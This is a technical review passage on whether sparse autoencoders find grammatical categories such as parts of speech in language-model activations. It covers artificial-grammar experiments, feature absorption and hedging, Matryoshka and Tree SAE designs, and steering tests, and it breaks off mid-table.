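Treebank annotators make mistakes, and linguists disagree about the categories. Scoring the latents more carefully fixes neither problem, but researchers can avoid both by using an artificial language. They write a small grammar, generate text from it, train a transformer on the text and an SAE on the transformer's activations, and compare the latents with the rules that produced each word.

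Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, did this with three languages. Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested brackets of two types, such as ([ ]). Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the numbers it applies to. The third is a fragment of English with these rules:

S → NP VP

NP → Pro | N | NP Conj NP | Adj N

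VP → V | V NP | VP Conj VP | VP Adv

Vertical bars separate alternatives. A program starts with S and keeps replacing symbols at random, with fixed probabilities, until only words remain. The rules allow sentences with the same form as *Guitarists play old songs loudly*. The vocabulary has 60 words, ten for each of six parts of speech, and the language has no agreement, relative clauses or inflection.

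The parts of speech in this language are indisputable, but how words group into phrases is partly open to dispute. Three nouns joined by two conjunctions can be parsed as two different trees, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could describe the same languages.

The transformers had two layers and represented each token with 128 numbers. More than 99 percent of the strings they generated were grammatical. The SAEs had 128 to 1,024 latents and took the first layer's output as input.

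### Latents for word classes, brackets and counters

Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand, guessed what each one responded to, and measured how well the guess correlated with the latent's activation. In the English fragment, the correlations were 0.999 for an adverb latent, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions. This is close to one latent per category, which Bondielli and colleagues did not find for any tag in real English. The paper mentions latents for every part of speech, but its list of correlations has none for nouns or pronouns. Noun latents would be especially interesting because what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The transformer has to track that difference, and one could check whether the latents do too.

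In the bracket language, one latent fired when at least 11 brackets were open (correlation 0.924). Others took matching values on an opening bracket and the bracket that closed it. In the arithmetic language, a latent fired when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the sequence (correlation 0.972). This latent can't be detecting particular symbols, because it fires both on an initial operator that takes one number and on the first number after an initial operator that takes two.

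The SAEs whose latents correlated with parts of speech allowed 128 latents to be active at once, the same as the dimension of the activation vector. Their codes were therefore much less sparse, relative to that dimension, than those of SAEs for large language models, which weakens the comparison between the two.

### Dependence on training settings

To see how much the settings mattered, Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still grammatical. The table gives the results for TopK SAEs under four ways of rescaling the vectors, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

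| What is rescaled | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
| Input and decoder directions, with an added offset | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| Input | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.37 |

SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations did far worse. Their best average was 33.31 percent for arithmetic, and they never exceeded 1.13 percent for English. Menon and colleagues conclude that such SAEs consistently fail to find interpretable latents, although they list one, for the last symbol of an expression, with a correlation of 0.984.

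These percentages measure whether the reconstruction preserves the information the transformer uses. They don't directly measure whether any latents represent parts of speech. Averaging also hides the results of the best individual SAEs. Still, the differences are large enough that failing to find a category with one SAE is weak evidence that the transformer lacks it.

Knowing the grammar doesn't reveal how a transformer encodes it, so some researchers skip the transformer and generate activation vectors from known directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a large scale. In a smaller test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three SAE designs, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions.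 A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing features known to be present.

### Latents that leave the output unchanged

In the English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective. If the transformer uses the adjective latent, raising it should produce more nouns. As the model generated text, Menon and colleagues held the latent at one of eleven values on every token, from minus its maximum to its maximum. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. Changing the latents for other parts of speech had no effect either. In the arithmetic language, they gave the model four incomplete expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts. The model supplied the right number each time, whatever the value of the counter latent.

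With up to 128 latents active, others may carry the same information, so changing one might not be enough. Hanna and Mueller changed groups of latents when they reversed Pythia 70M's preferred readings. The transformer may also encode the property but not rely on it. The choice of a legal next bracket, for instance, depends on which bracket was opened last and whether any is still open, but not on whether the depth is 11 or 12.

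Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found evidence for this second explanation without using SAEs. A linear probe could estimate depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 in their basic model. In harder bracket languages, removing the probe's direction did not reduce accuracy. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random attention link. However, removing directions found by probes from the vectors that determine attention disrupted attention to the correct bracket. The model may use some of this information to decide where to attend, even though it does not need it elsewhere.

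### Training latents to have an effect

Menon and colleagues proposed adding a term to the SAE loss:

L_caus = ‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²

Here l₁ and l₂ are the sparse codes of two tokens in the same string, chosen for their similarity, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The function g covers every step from the decoder to the model's scores for the next token. The term is small when mixing two codes mixes their outputs in the same proportions, so that a gradual change to a code changes the output gradually and predictably.

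SAEs trained this way had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that affected the output as the grammar predicts. Raising the adjective latent produced more nouns, and raising verb latents produced fewer verbs. Once the mix of words shifted, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. Menon and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to separate correlated properties. A simpler explanation is that they raised the latent on every token. If the model then predicts a noun after every word, it will put nouns next to each other, which this grammar never allows. A successful intervention would therefore also reduce the share of grammatical sentences.

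The new term gives latents for word classes an effect on the output, but it also selects against latents for structure, which is a more serious problem for the study of syntax. It favors latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear. Because attention is highly nonlinear, these latents tend to act through the MLP block instead. When Menon and colleagues raised an adjective latent, the change in the MLP's output alone reproduced almost the entire effect. The model can predict what may follow an adjective, verb or adverb from that word alone, but after a noun, pronoun or conjunction it also needs earlier words. In the bracket and arithmetic languages, prediction always depends on earlier symbols, and the new SAEs had no interpretable latents for those languages.

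### How an encoder's shape limits its latents

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design can isolate only categories that occupy regions of a certain shape in activation space. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so the boundary of its active region is flat. In two dimensions, this boundary is a straight line, and the latent is active everywhere on one side of it.

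Their simplest experiment has two dimensions and six round clusters of points, each standing for a category. If the layout is pictured as a clock face, the clusters at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are three units from the center, and those at 2, 6 and 10 o'clock are one unit away. A straight line can separate the 12 o'clock cluster from the others. The 2 o'clock cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer clusters, so any line leaves at least one outer cluster on the same side as it. No single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can therefore isolate the 2 o'clock cluster.

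This held in the trained SAEs, where ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. A latent gets exactly 0.5 if it covers the inner cluster and both its outer neighbors, because its recall is then 1 and its precision is one third. A better-placed line could include just one neighbor and reach an F1 of 0.67.

A TopK latent is active only when it is among the k largest, so its active region is a wedge that starts at the center. A wedge could isolate an inner cluster because all six clusters lie in different directions, but the TopK latents did not fit the inner cluster well. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits some categories better than others if the categories vary along different numbers of dimensions.

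Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which gives each latent i a location wᵢ, or prototype, instead of a boundary. Its code is

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²),

where λ now controls how quickly a latent's value falls with distance. Sparsemax subtracts one number from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the rest add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3, the three latents get the values 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Latents therefore fire near their prototypes, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster, although it also split one cluster in two.

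A standard SAE could still mark the 2 o'clock cluster with two latents, one that also covers the 12 o'clock cluster and one that also covers the 4 o'clock cluster. The two would fire together only on the 2 o'clock cluster. A category that needs several latents may therefore be a single region that no single latent can isolate. A yes-or-no linear probe can test this, because it has the same flat boundary as a ReLU latent. If such a probe can isolate nouns, the shape of the encoder is not what prevents a noun latent from forming. Flat boundaries are also much less restrictive in thousands of dimensions than in two.

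### Parts of speech as clusters

Hindupur and colleagues then used the same English grammar as Menon and colleagues, again with a two-layer transformer and 128 numbers per token. When they projected the activations onto the three dimensions with the most variation, the parts of speech formed visible clusters. The clusters varied along different numbers of dimensions, so TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each one well.

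Several of SpaDE's prototypes covered different parts of each cluster, and its best latents reached an F1 of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and the best sparsity level differed between parts of speech. In all three standard designs, some latents for different parts of speech tended to fire together, which did not happen in SpaDE. The tuning favored the standard SAEs, since the researchers reported those SAEs' best results over a range of settings but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters. However, the standard SAEs had only 256 latents. With 1,024, Menon and colleagues found TopK latents that came close to isolating four of the parts of speech.

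SpaDE's codes also distinguished the same part of speech at different positions in the sentence. This could be useful for syntax, but it could also break up categories, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialized. The researchers also tested only mutually exclusive categories. Part-of-speech tags fit that description, but a word can be a noun, an object and the end of a verb phrase at once, and it is unclear how well prototypes would handle such overlap.

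Results on the board game Othello suggest that SpaDE's advantage depends on the task. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight SAE designs on a transformer trained on lists of moves. They tried to detect illegal moves from how far the sparse code shifted from one move to the next. A gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, did best, with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the raw activations. This test didn't measure whether single latents match categories, so it doesn't contradict the part-of-speech result.

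### What a 60-word language leaves out

In these grammars, the choice of noun is independent of everything else in the sentence. Knowing which of the ten nouns had occurred would not help to predict the next word, so training puts little pressure on the transformer to distinguish them. In real English the particular noun does help, and word identity far outweighed grammatical role in the noun activations that Houghton and colleagues averaged. Part-of-speech latents are therefore unusually likely in the artificial language. The experiments show that an SAE can find word classes when the classes are most of what there is to encode, which is much easier than finding them among thousands of words with their own meanings and patterns of use.

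Each word also has only one part of speech, so there are no words like *drink*, which can be a noun or a verb. All ten words in each class are in the training data, so one can't test whether a latent extends to new words.

A larger vocabulary would solve only part of this. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) uses an artificial language with about 50,000 word forms, including singular and plural nouns and tensed verbs, but still says it is infeasible to reproduce the full complexity of natural parts of speech in a controlled grammar. The alternative, according to *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026), is to alter a natural corpus by rule, which keeps the corpus's richness but also its uncontrolled properties.

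Neither SAE study reports latents for noun phrases or verb phrases, although the grammar makes these phrases easy to label. Such latents are worth looking for, since *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li showing that transformers trained on such grammars encode phrase symbols in their activations.

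Another approach is to hide a known variable in realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steers a language model along SAE directions as it writes ordinary prose, switching between directions according to preset probabilities, and then trains a second model on this text. The method could in principle plant something like a grammatical category. But because SAE directions define the planted variable, a later SAE might find it more easily than a category that arose without an SAE.

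## What happens to grammatical categories as the dictionary grows

A separate latent for each noun was of little use to an SAE trained on the artificial English. Such latents are more useful for real English, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. Simple arithmetic suggests that these word latents will then take over part of what any broader latent, such as one for nouns, would otherwise represent. Experiments confirm this for first letters and for families of words such as months and animals, but it is still mostly a prediction for parts of speech.

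### Why a latent for *dog* takes over "noun"

Suppose the activation vector at *dog* is x = n + g, where n is a unit vector that all nouns share and g is a perpendicular unit vector for dogs. An SAE with one latent for each direction gives both latents a value of 1, so its activations add up to 2.

A cheaper code exists. If the dog latent's direction is the diagonal (n + g)/√2, which also has length 1, this latent can rebuild the vector alone with a value of √2:

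√2 × (n + g)/√2 = n + g.

The reconstruction is identical, but the total activation is 1.41 instead of 2. In a ReLU SAE, whose loss includes a penalty of λ times the total activation, this lowers the loss by 0.59λ each time *dog* occurs. Replacing two active latents with one also helps in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which restrict the number of active latents instead.

The saving requires the noun latent to be inactive on *dog*, since otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of n. Training can achieve this by changing the noun latent's encoder from n to n − g, so that its activation is 1 − 0 = 1 on *cat* and 1 − 1 = 0 on *dog*. Its decoder direction is still n and its strongest examples are still nouns, so the problem is visible only when someone checks the nouns on which it is inactive.

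Merging the noun and dog directions into one latent lowers the sparsity penalty even when the noun direction is stronger. If the noun part has strength p and the dog part has strength q, the penalty is p + q for separate latents and √(p² + q²) for a merged one, which is always less. The difference rises from 0.59 when p = q = 1 to 0.84 when p = 3 and q = 1.

The same thing can happen with *cat*, *house* and every other noun frequent enough to have its own latent. In an invented language with 10,000 nouns, suppose each noun's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of real vocabularies. The noun latent would miss 53 percent of noun occurrences if the 100 most common nouns had their own latents, and 76 percent if the 1,000 most common did. It would still fire only on nouns, but only on the less common ones.

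A word's latent can take over the category this way only if the word implies the category. *Dog* is almost always a noun, but a latent for *drink* that contained n would be wrong whenever *drink* was a verb. The gaps in the noun latent's firing should therefore fall mainly on unambiguous words, unless the SAE has separate latents for the two uses of *drink*. The strengths of the word and noun parts also have to stay roughly in proportion. If context strengthens only the noun part, the merged latent can't match the change, and the noun latent may fire weakly to make up the difference.

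Dependency relations should behave differently, because *guitarist* does not imply "subject". An SAE could still reduce the number of active latents by having one latent for *guitarist* as a subject and another for *guitarist* as an object. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes this kind of composition with colors and shapes: six latents can describe any combination of three colors and three shapes with two active at a time, while nine latents can do it with one. Similarly, 1,000 nouns in two roles would need 1,002 latents with two active at a time, or 2,000 with one. Splitting a relation this way therefore requires many extra latents, whereas splitting "noun" requires none beyond the word latents the dictionary already has.

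### The first-letter experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified this effect and named it feature absorption. They first trained an SAE with four latents on vectors made from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only alongside a more common one, the common direction's latent did not activate when both were present, and the rarer direction's latent contained both directions. The SAE had enough latents to represent each direction separately, so a shortage of latents can't explain the failure.

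To study absorption in language models, they chose a property with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word. From the activations at that word, they trained a linear probe for each letter, then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none had letter latents as accurate as the probes. The sparsest SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and the least sparse ones tended to have the reverse.

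One latent at layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with *s*, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on *short*, where a latent for that specific word fires instead. The word latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe for *s* as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with *s*". When the researchers ablated the word latent, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they ablated any other latent. When they first removed the *s* component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect. The model's information about the first letter of *short* therefore passes through the word latent.

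Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for its letter are inactive, and a single other latent that is partly aligned with the probe has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate, which they plot but do not give as numbers, rose with dictionary size and sparsity. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Their criterion probably undercounts absorption because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the main latent activates weakly.

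Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, which can leave categories intact. In one SAE at layer 0, the letter *l* had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase, but a researcher could still describe both and combine them into one category. Similarly, a dictionary with one latent for singular nouns and another for plural nouns would still follow grammar. Absorption could instead leave a noun latent that skips *dog*, *house* and several hundred other words, exceptions that no grammatical rule describes.

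*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeats the first-letter task and also reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in some of the sparsest ReLU SAEs, the main latents for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 percent of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. Those SAEs had no latent that represented the letter. To diagnose absorption in a noun latent, one would therefore have to show both that it has low recall and that the latents for the missing words carry the noun direction.

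### Word families

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) comes closest to testing nouns. It extends the absorption measure to ten families of words: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Most of these words are nouns or names. The measure estimates how much of a family's representation comes from other latents when its main latents do not fully account for it.

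In SAEs with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2 small, mean absorption for semantic families was 53 percent for TopK, 55 percent for BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than on each token) and 46 percent for Matryoshka SAEs. For first letters, the BatchTopK figure was 25 percent. Absorption therefore also affects properties that concern meaning, and it can be worse for them than for spelling. However, these families are much smaller than the class of nouns and are defined by meaning rather than grammar.

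Dalili and Mahdavi also propose a cause of splitting that does not depend on one feature implying another. A property may occupy a space of several dimensions rather than a single direction. The months form a ring in the activations of Mistral 7B, for example, and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time for the month needs many latents spaced around the ring. They prove that, if the property's vectors vary in enough directions, the number of latents required is at least proportional to

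(t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

t is the length of the vectors, ε is the allowed error, d is the number of dimensions, and k is the number of latents that can be active at once for this property. With d = 3 and k = 1, halving the allowed error multiplies this lower bound by four. Once k reaches d, only d latents are needed.

Nouns differ from one another in many ways, so their representation probably has many dimensions. Sparsity can split a property with many dimensions across more latents even if the dictionary stays the same size. In a test on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi lowered the number of active latents from 64 to 32. The number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for a 4-dimensional feature stayed near 8.

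Their alternative design replaces single latents with groups of six that switch on and off together. Whether a group is active can indicate the family, and its six values can indicate the member. Family absorption fell to 24 percent. A classifier using one group identified the member with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent using up to six latents of a BatchTopK SAE. Reconstruction was slightly worse. A noun group could avoid the choice between "noun" and "dog", but six numbers could hardly distinguish thousands of nouns, so the SAE would still need other latents for their meanings.

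### Mixed features in small dictionaries

A small dictionary does not solve the problem, because correlated features then share a latent, which is called hedging. Suppose a dictionary has room for a noun latent but not a plural latent, and a quarter of nouns are plural. The activations are n for singular nouns and n + p for plural ones. A latent that points along n leaves an average squared error of 0.25 per noun, all of it from plurals. Tilting the latent toward p, with 0.3 of p for every 1 of n, reduces the average error to 0.17, so the SAE does better with a latent that mixes "noun" and "plural".

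In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues computed the loss for two features in the same proportions and also found that a mixture of the two gave the lowest loss. Adding a sparsity penalty did not change this, because the noun latent fires equally often with or without the mixing. Hedging thus comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity term.

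They measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, training it further, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. The effect in Gemma 2 2B was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case, an old latent for an HTML attribute lost a component to a new latent for style sheet links, which use that attribute.

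A latent in a small dictionary might have good recall for nouns without being a clean noun latent. Since plurals would activate it more strongly than singulars, it could also look like a plural latent to someone who examined only its strongest examples.

### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. A noun latent in the inner dictionary has to activate on *dog*, because no other latent there would supply the noun direction. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which some features always occurred with a broader one, as "comma" does with "punctuation mark". A standard SAE absorbed the broader feature, but a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents recovered it.

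The results on language models are less consistent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on Gemma 2 2B in which Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, but it notes that another training run may not produce the same latents. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2 small, the Matryoshka SAEs reduced family absorption only modestly. The BatchTopK SAEs did better than the Matryoshka SAEs on their stricter first-letter measure, which requires the main latents to be almost inactive.

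The inner levels also behave like small SAEs, so they hedge more. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues note that hedging adds a bit of "dog" to the noun latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave each level its own weight in the loss. On artificial data with three equally common narrow features, the right weight almost cancelled both errors. When the narrow features differed in frequency, no single weight worked perfectly, and the broad feature's latent still mixed in some of the most common one and partly excluded the least common. Nouns differ enormously in frequency, so a single weight would probably leave a noun latent too strong on some words and too weak on others.

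*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each narrow latent has a parent and can fire only if the parent does, so a dog latent below a noun latent couldn't stop the noun latent from firing. But a dog latent attached directly to the root of the tree, which imposes no condition, could still absorb the noun direction. The SAE assigns parents during training, so the design doesn't guarantee any particular hierarchy.

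On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs had an advantage in dictionaries of about 6,000 latents, but this advantage had largely disappeared at 49,000. Cao and colleagues describe a parent latent for expressions of time, such as *today*, *morning* and the weekdays, and a tree that separates company names into narrower groups. They did not test for grammatical categories.

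Their work does show how such a test could go wrong. Earlier methods treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active nearly every time the other was. By this standard, a latent that fired on about 20 percent of tokens and had no recognizable meaning counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. A noun latent would fire nearly as often, so it could be misclassified in the same way. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both latents to be similar to that of a probe trained to detect when the narrower one fires.

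It is therefore unknown whether either design keeps broad grammatical latents. If they exist, they are most likely in the innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE, which in *Feature Hedging* has only 128 latents, too few to devote many to individual words.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If there were a correct list of features, larger dictionaries might come closer to it, and we could check whether "noun" was on it. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error because they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased it because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, and these were useful only when they replaced similar latents.

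Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase *make sure*. Larger dictionaries therefore add new latents as well as dividing existing ones. Some latents in the larger SAEs also resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combined properties the smaller SAE represented separately.

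Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four to describe each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with *E*. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Still, a language model given the descriptions of a latent's units picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-SAE's units also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

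A meta-SAE could test for absorption in nouns. If the latents for *dog* and *house* have both absorbed the noun direction, the meta-SAE should find a unit they share with hundreds of other noun latents. Leask and colleagues print examples for Einstein, rugby and the Android operating system, and none has a unit for a part of speech. This is weak evidence, since there are only three examples and a language model wrote the original labels.

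They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. Bondielli and colleagues needed 34 latents to cover nouns at one dictionary size, and a larger or smaller dictionary could therefore give a very different number.

### How common single-word latents are

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched 3.9 million latents from six models for ones that respond to a single word. A latent qualified if, among its 20 strongest activations, the second-strongest was at least 30 percent below the strongest, at least 60 percent fell on the same word, and that word was a whole word, not a fragment.

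In GPT-2 small, 364 latents passed, or 0.12 percent of the latents across all 12 layers. Cho and colleagues report 1.48 percent because they divide the total for all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. Layer 0 contains 331 of the 364, which is 1.35 percent of that layer's latents.

The test is conservative, so these figures are closer to a minimum than an estimate. As defined, the first condition would exclude an ideal *dog* latent, one that fired equally strongly every time the word occurred. Without the whole-word condition, 4,227 latents pass.

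The latents that pass also respond to word families rather than single words, and these families include different parts of speech. One latent responds to *climb*, *climbed*, *climbs* and *climber*, another to *Egypt* and *Egyptian*, and a third to *triangle* and *triangular*. A latent for both *climb* and *climber* could not absorb "noun" or "verb" without making errors, so some word latents will not leave a gap in a grammatical latent.

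As the argument about splitting predicts, these latents become more common in larger dictionaries. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, their share rose from 0.8 percent of 3,072 latents (about 25) to 1.48 percent of 24,576 (364). In Gemma 2 2B, the share at layer 12 was about 1 percent with both 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but Cho and colleagues used a different method there. It considers only the top 1 percent of latents on one of its scores, so the share could not have risen much.

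*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents using words with two senses. It measures the share of latents active on a word that respond about equally to both senses. This share was similar in the two dictionaries, for example 32 and 33 percent at layer 0, and 29 and 26 percent at layer 11. Quadrupling the dictionary did not make latents much more specific to one sense. But a latent that responds to both senses is not necessarily tied to that word. If both senses are nouns, a latent for nouns in general would also respond to both and count toward the share.

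Cho and colleagues tested whether single-word latents affect the model's predictions by ablating them one at a time and measuring the change in the model's score for the latent's word as the next token. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating these latents lowered the score significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength. The average effect was small for nouns, and only 13 percent of the latents for common nouns changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 38 percent for function words and 58 percent for numbers.

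The consequences also depended on the SAE. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word's rank among the model's predictions at most doubled for 96 to 98 percent of latents, so other latents probably carried much the same information. For Gemma 2 with Google's SAEs, the figure was 62 to 71 percent.

These ablations provide little evidence about grammar. At *dog*, they measure how likely the model is to predict *dog* again, not whether it still treats the word as a noun. If the dog latent has absorbed the noun direction, ablating that latent should also make the model less likely to predict words that can follow a noun, such as verbs. Measuring this effect would be a more direct test than either the letter task or the word families.

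### Tests on grammatical categories

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues explain that parts of speech should be the most affected by both problems because they are so general that most other features imply one of them. They are also among the few researchers to have tested this kind of feature. For each of seven Penn Treebank tags, they found the single latent that best detected it in Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents. Giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger level produced better results on several measures than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. They chart the part-of-speech scores but don't give the numbers.

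This test would provide little evidence about fragmentation even with exact scores. The seven tags are for *to*, prepositions, determiners, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, personal pronouns and the possessive ending. Six of these are small closed classes, which a few word latents can cover. The test omits singular nouns, verbs and adjectives, which word latents should fragment most. The researchers also varied the weights of the levels, not the dictionary size, and either absorption or hedging could cause a low score.

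*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives direct evidence that a grammatical feature can split into near duplicates rather than into features for particular words. It describes two latents for plural nouns in Pythia 70M that interacted with later latents in almost the same way, and two for plural verbs that always fired together. The paper suggests that the SAEs had spuriously divided single features. Since the latents in each pair are so similar, neither has the gaps on particular words that absorption would produce.

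Some latents even broader than "noun" also remain in large dictionaries, such as the content-word latents that Sun and colleagues found and the similar feature in Anthropic's transcoder. These latents may have many gaps, however.

Researchers have shown that sparsity can produce absorption, that absorption occurs in real language models, and that it increases with dictionary size for first letters. Extending these findings to nouns, verbs and adjectives is a reasonable inference, because most words in these classes imply their category just as *short* implies the first letter *s*, and the high absorption in word families supports it. The inference is much weaker for subjects, objects and phrases, because the same word can occur in many positions.

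To test directly whether absorption breaks up the noun category, one could train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and find the best noun latent in each. If it does, that latent's recall should fall as the dictionary grows, the words it misses should be those with their own latents, and ablating those latents should stop a probe from classifying the words as nouns. Ambiguous words such as *drink* would be a useful comparison, since the noun latent should still fire on them.

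## Changing grammatical latents and observing the output

Even a latent that fired on every noun and nothing else might have no effect on the model's output. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, which rewards latents for anything that varies in them, including information that no later layer uses. Also, the encoder determines when a latent fires, while the latent's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and how later layers respond to that direction.

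A latent that fires on *walked* responds to a past-tense verb in the input, but at that point the model is predicting the next word, which usually isn't a verb. Raising this latent therefore won't necessarily produce more past-tense verbs, even if the model uses it for something else.

Researchers ablate a latent to test whether the output depends on it, and enhance it (steer it upward) to test whether it can produce an effect. The two tests can give different results for the same latent.

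### Detection and control in Llama 3.1 8B

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, measured separately how well latents detect a linguistic phenomenon and how well they control it. They took 18 phenomena from a linguistics textbook, including plural nouns, the past tense and linking verbs, and searched Llama 3.1 8B's TopK SAEs for latents that respond to them. For each phenomenon, they compared 80 sentences containing it with two kinds of altered sentence. Their minimal pairs change only the relevant part, even if the result is ungrammatical, so *The books on the shelf are all about history* becomes *The book on the shelf are all about history*. Their counterfactual sentences remove the phenomenon but stay grammatical, so the same sentence becomes *The book on the shelf is all about history*.

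Let p₁ be the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which a latent fires, and p₀ the share of sentences without it on which the latent fires. Jing and colleagues define a probability of necessity (PN), a probability of sufficiency (PS) and a combined score called Feature Representation Confidence (FRC):

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

FRC = 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS).

PN is high if the latent rarely fires without the phenomenon, and PS is high if adding the phenomenon nearly always makes the latent fire. The published values are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that they are simple proportions of 80 sentences rather than results of the formulas. The values for linking verbs, 90 and 95 percent, fit a latent that fires on 72 of the 80 sentences with a linking verb and does not fire on 76 of the 80 without one. The formulas would give almost the same scores for these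 counts.

To test control, the researchers set a latent to 0 or to 10 while the model generated text. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the result with text from the unedited model and judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. They repeated this with randomly chosen latents from the same layer. Let H be the share of trials in which enhancement made the phenomenon more prominent, A the share in which ablation made it less prominent, and H₀ and A₀ the same shares for random latents. The Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC) is

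E₁ = (H − H₀) / (1 − H₀)

E₂ = (A − A₀) / A

FIC = 2 × E₁ × E₂ / (E₁ + E₂).

The table gives all values as percentages.

| Phenomenon | FRC | H | H₀ | A | A₀ | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
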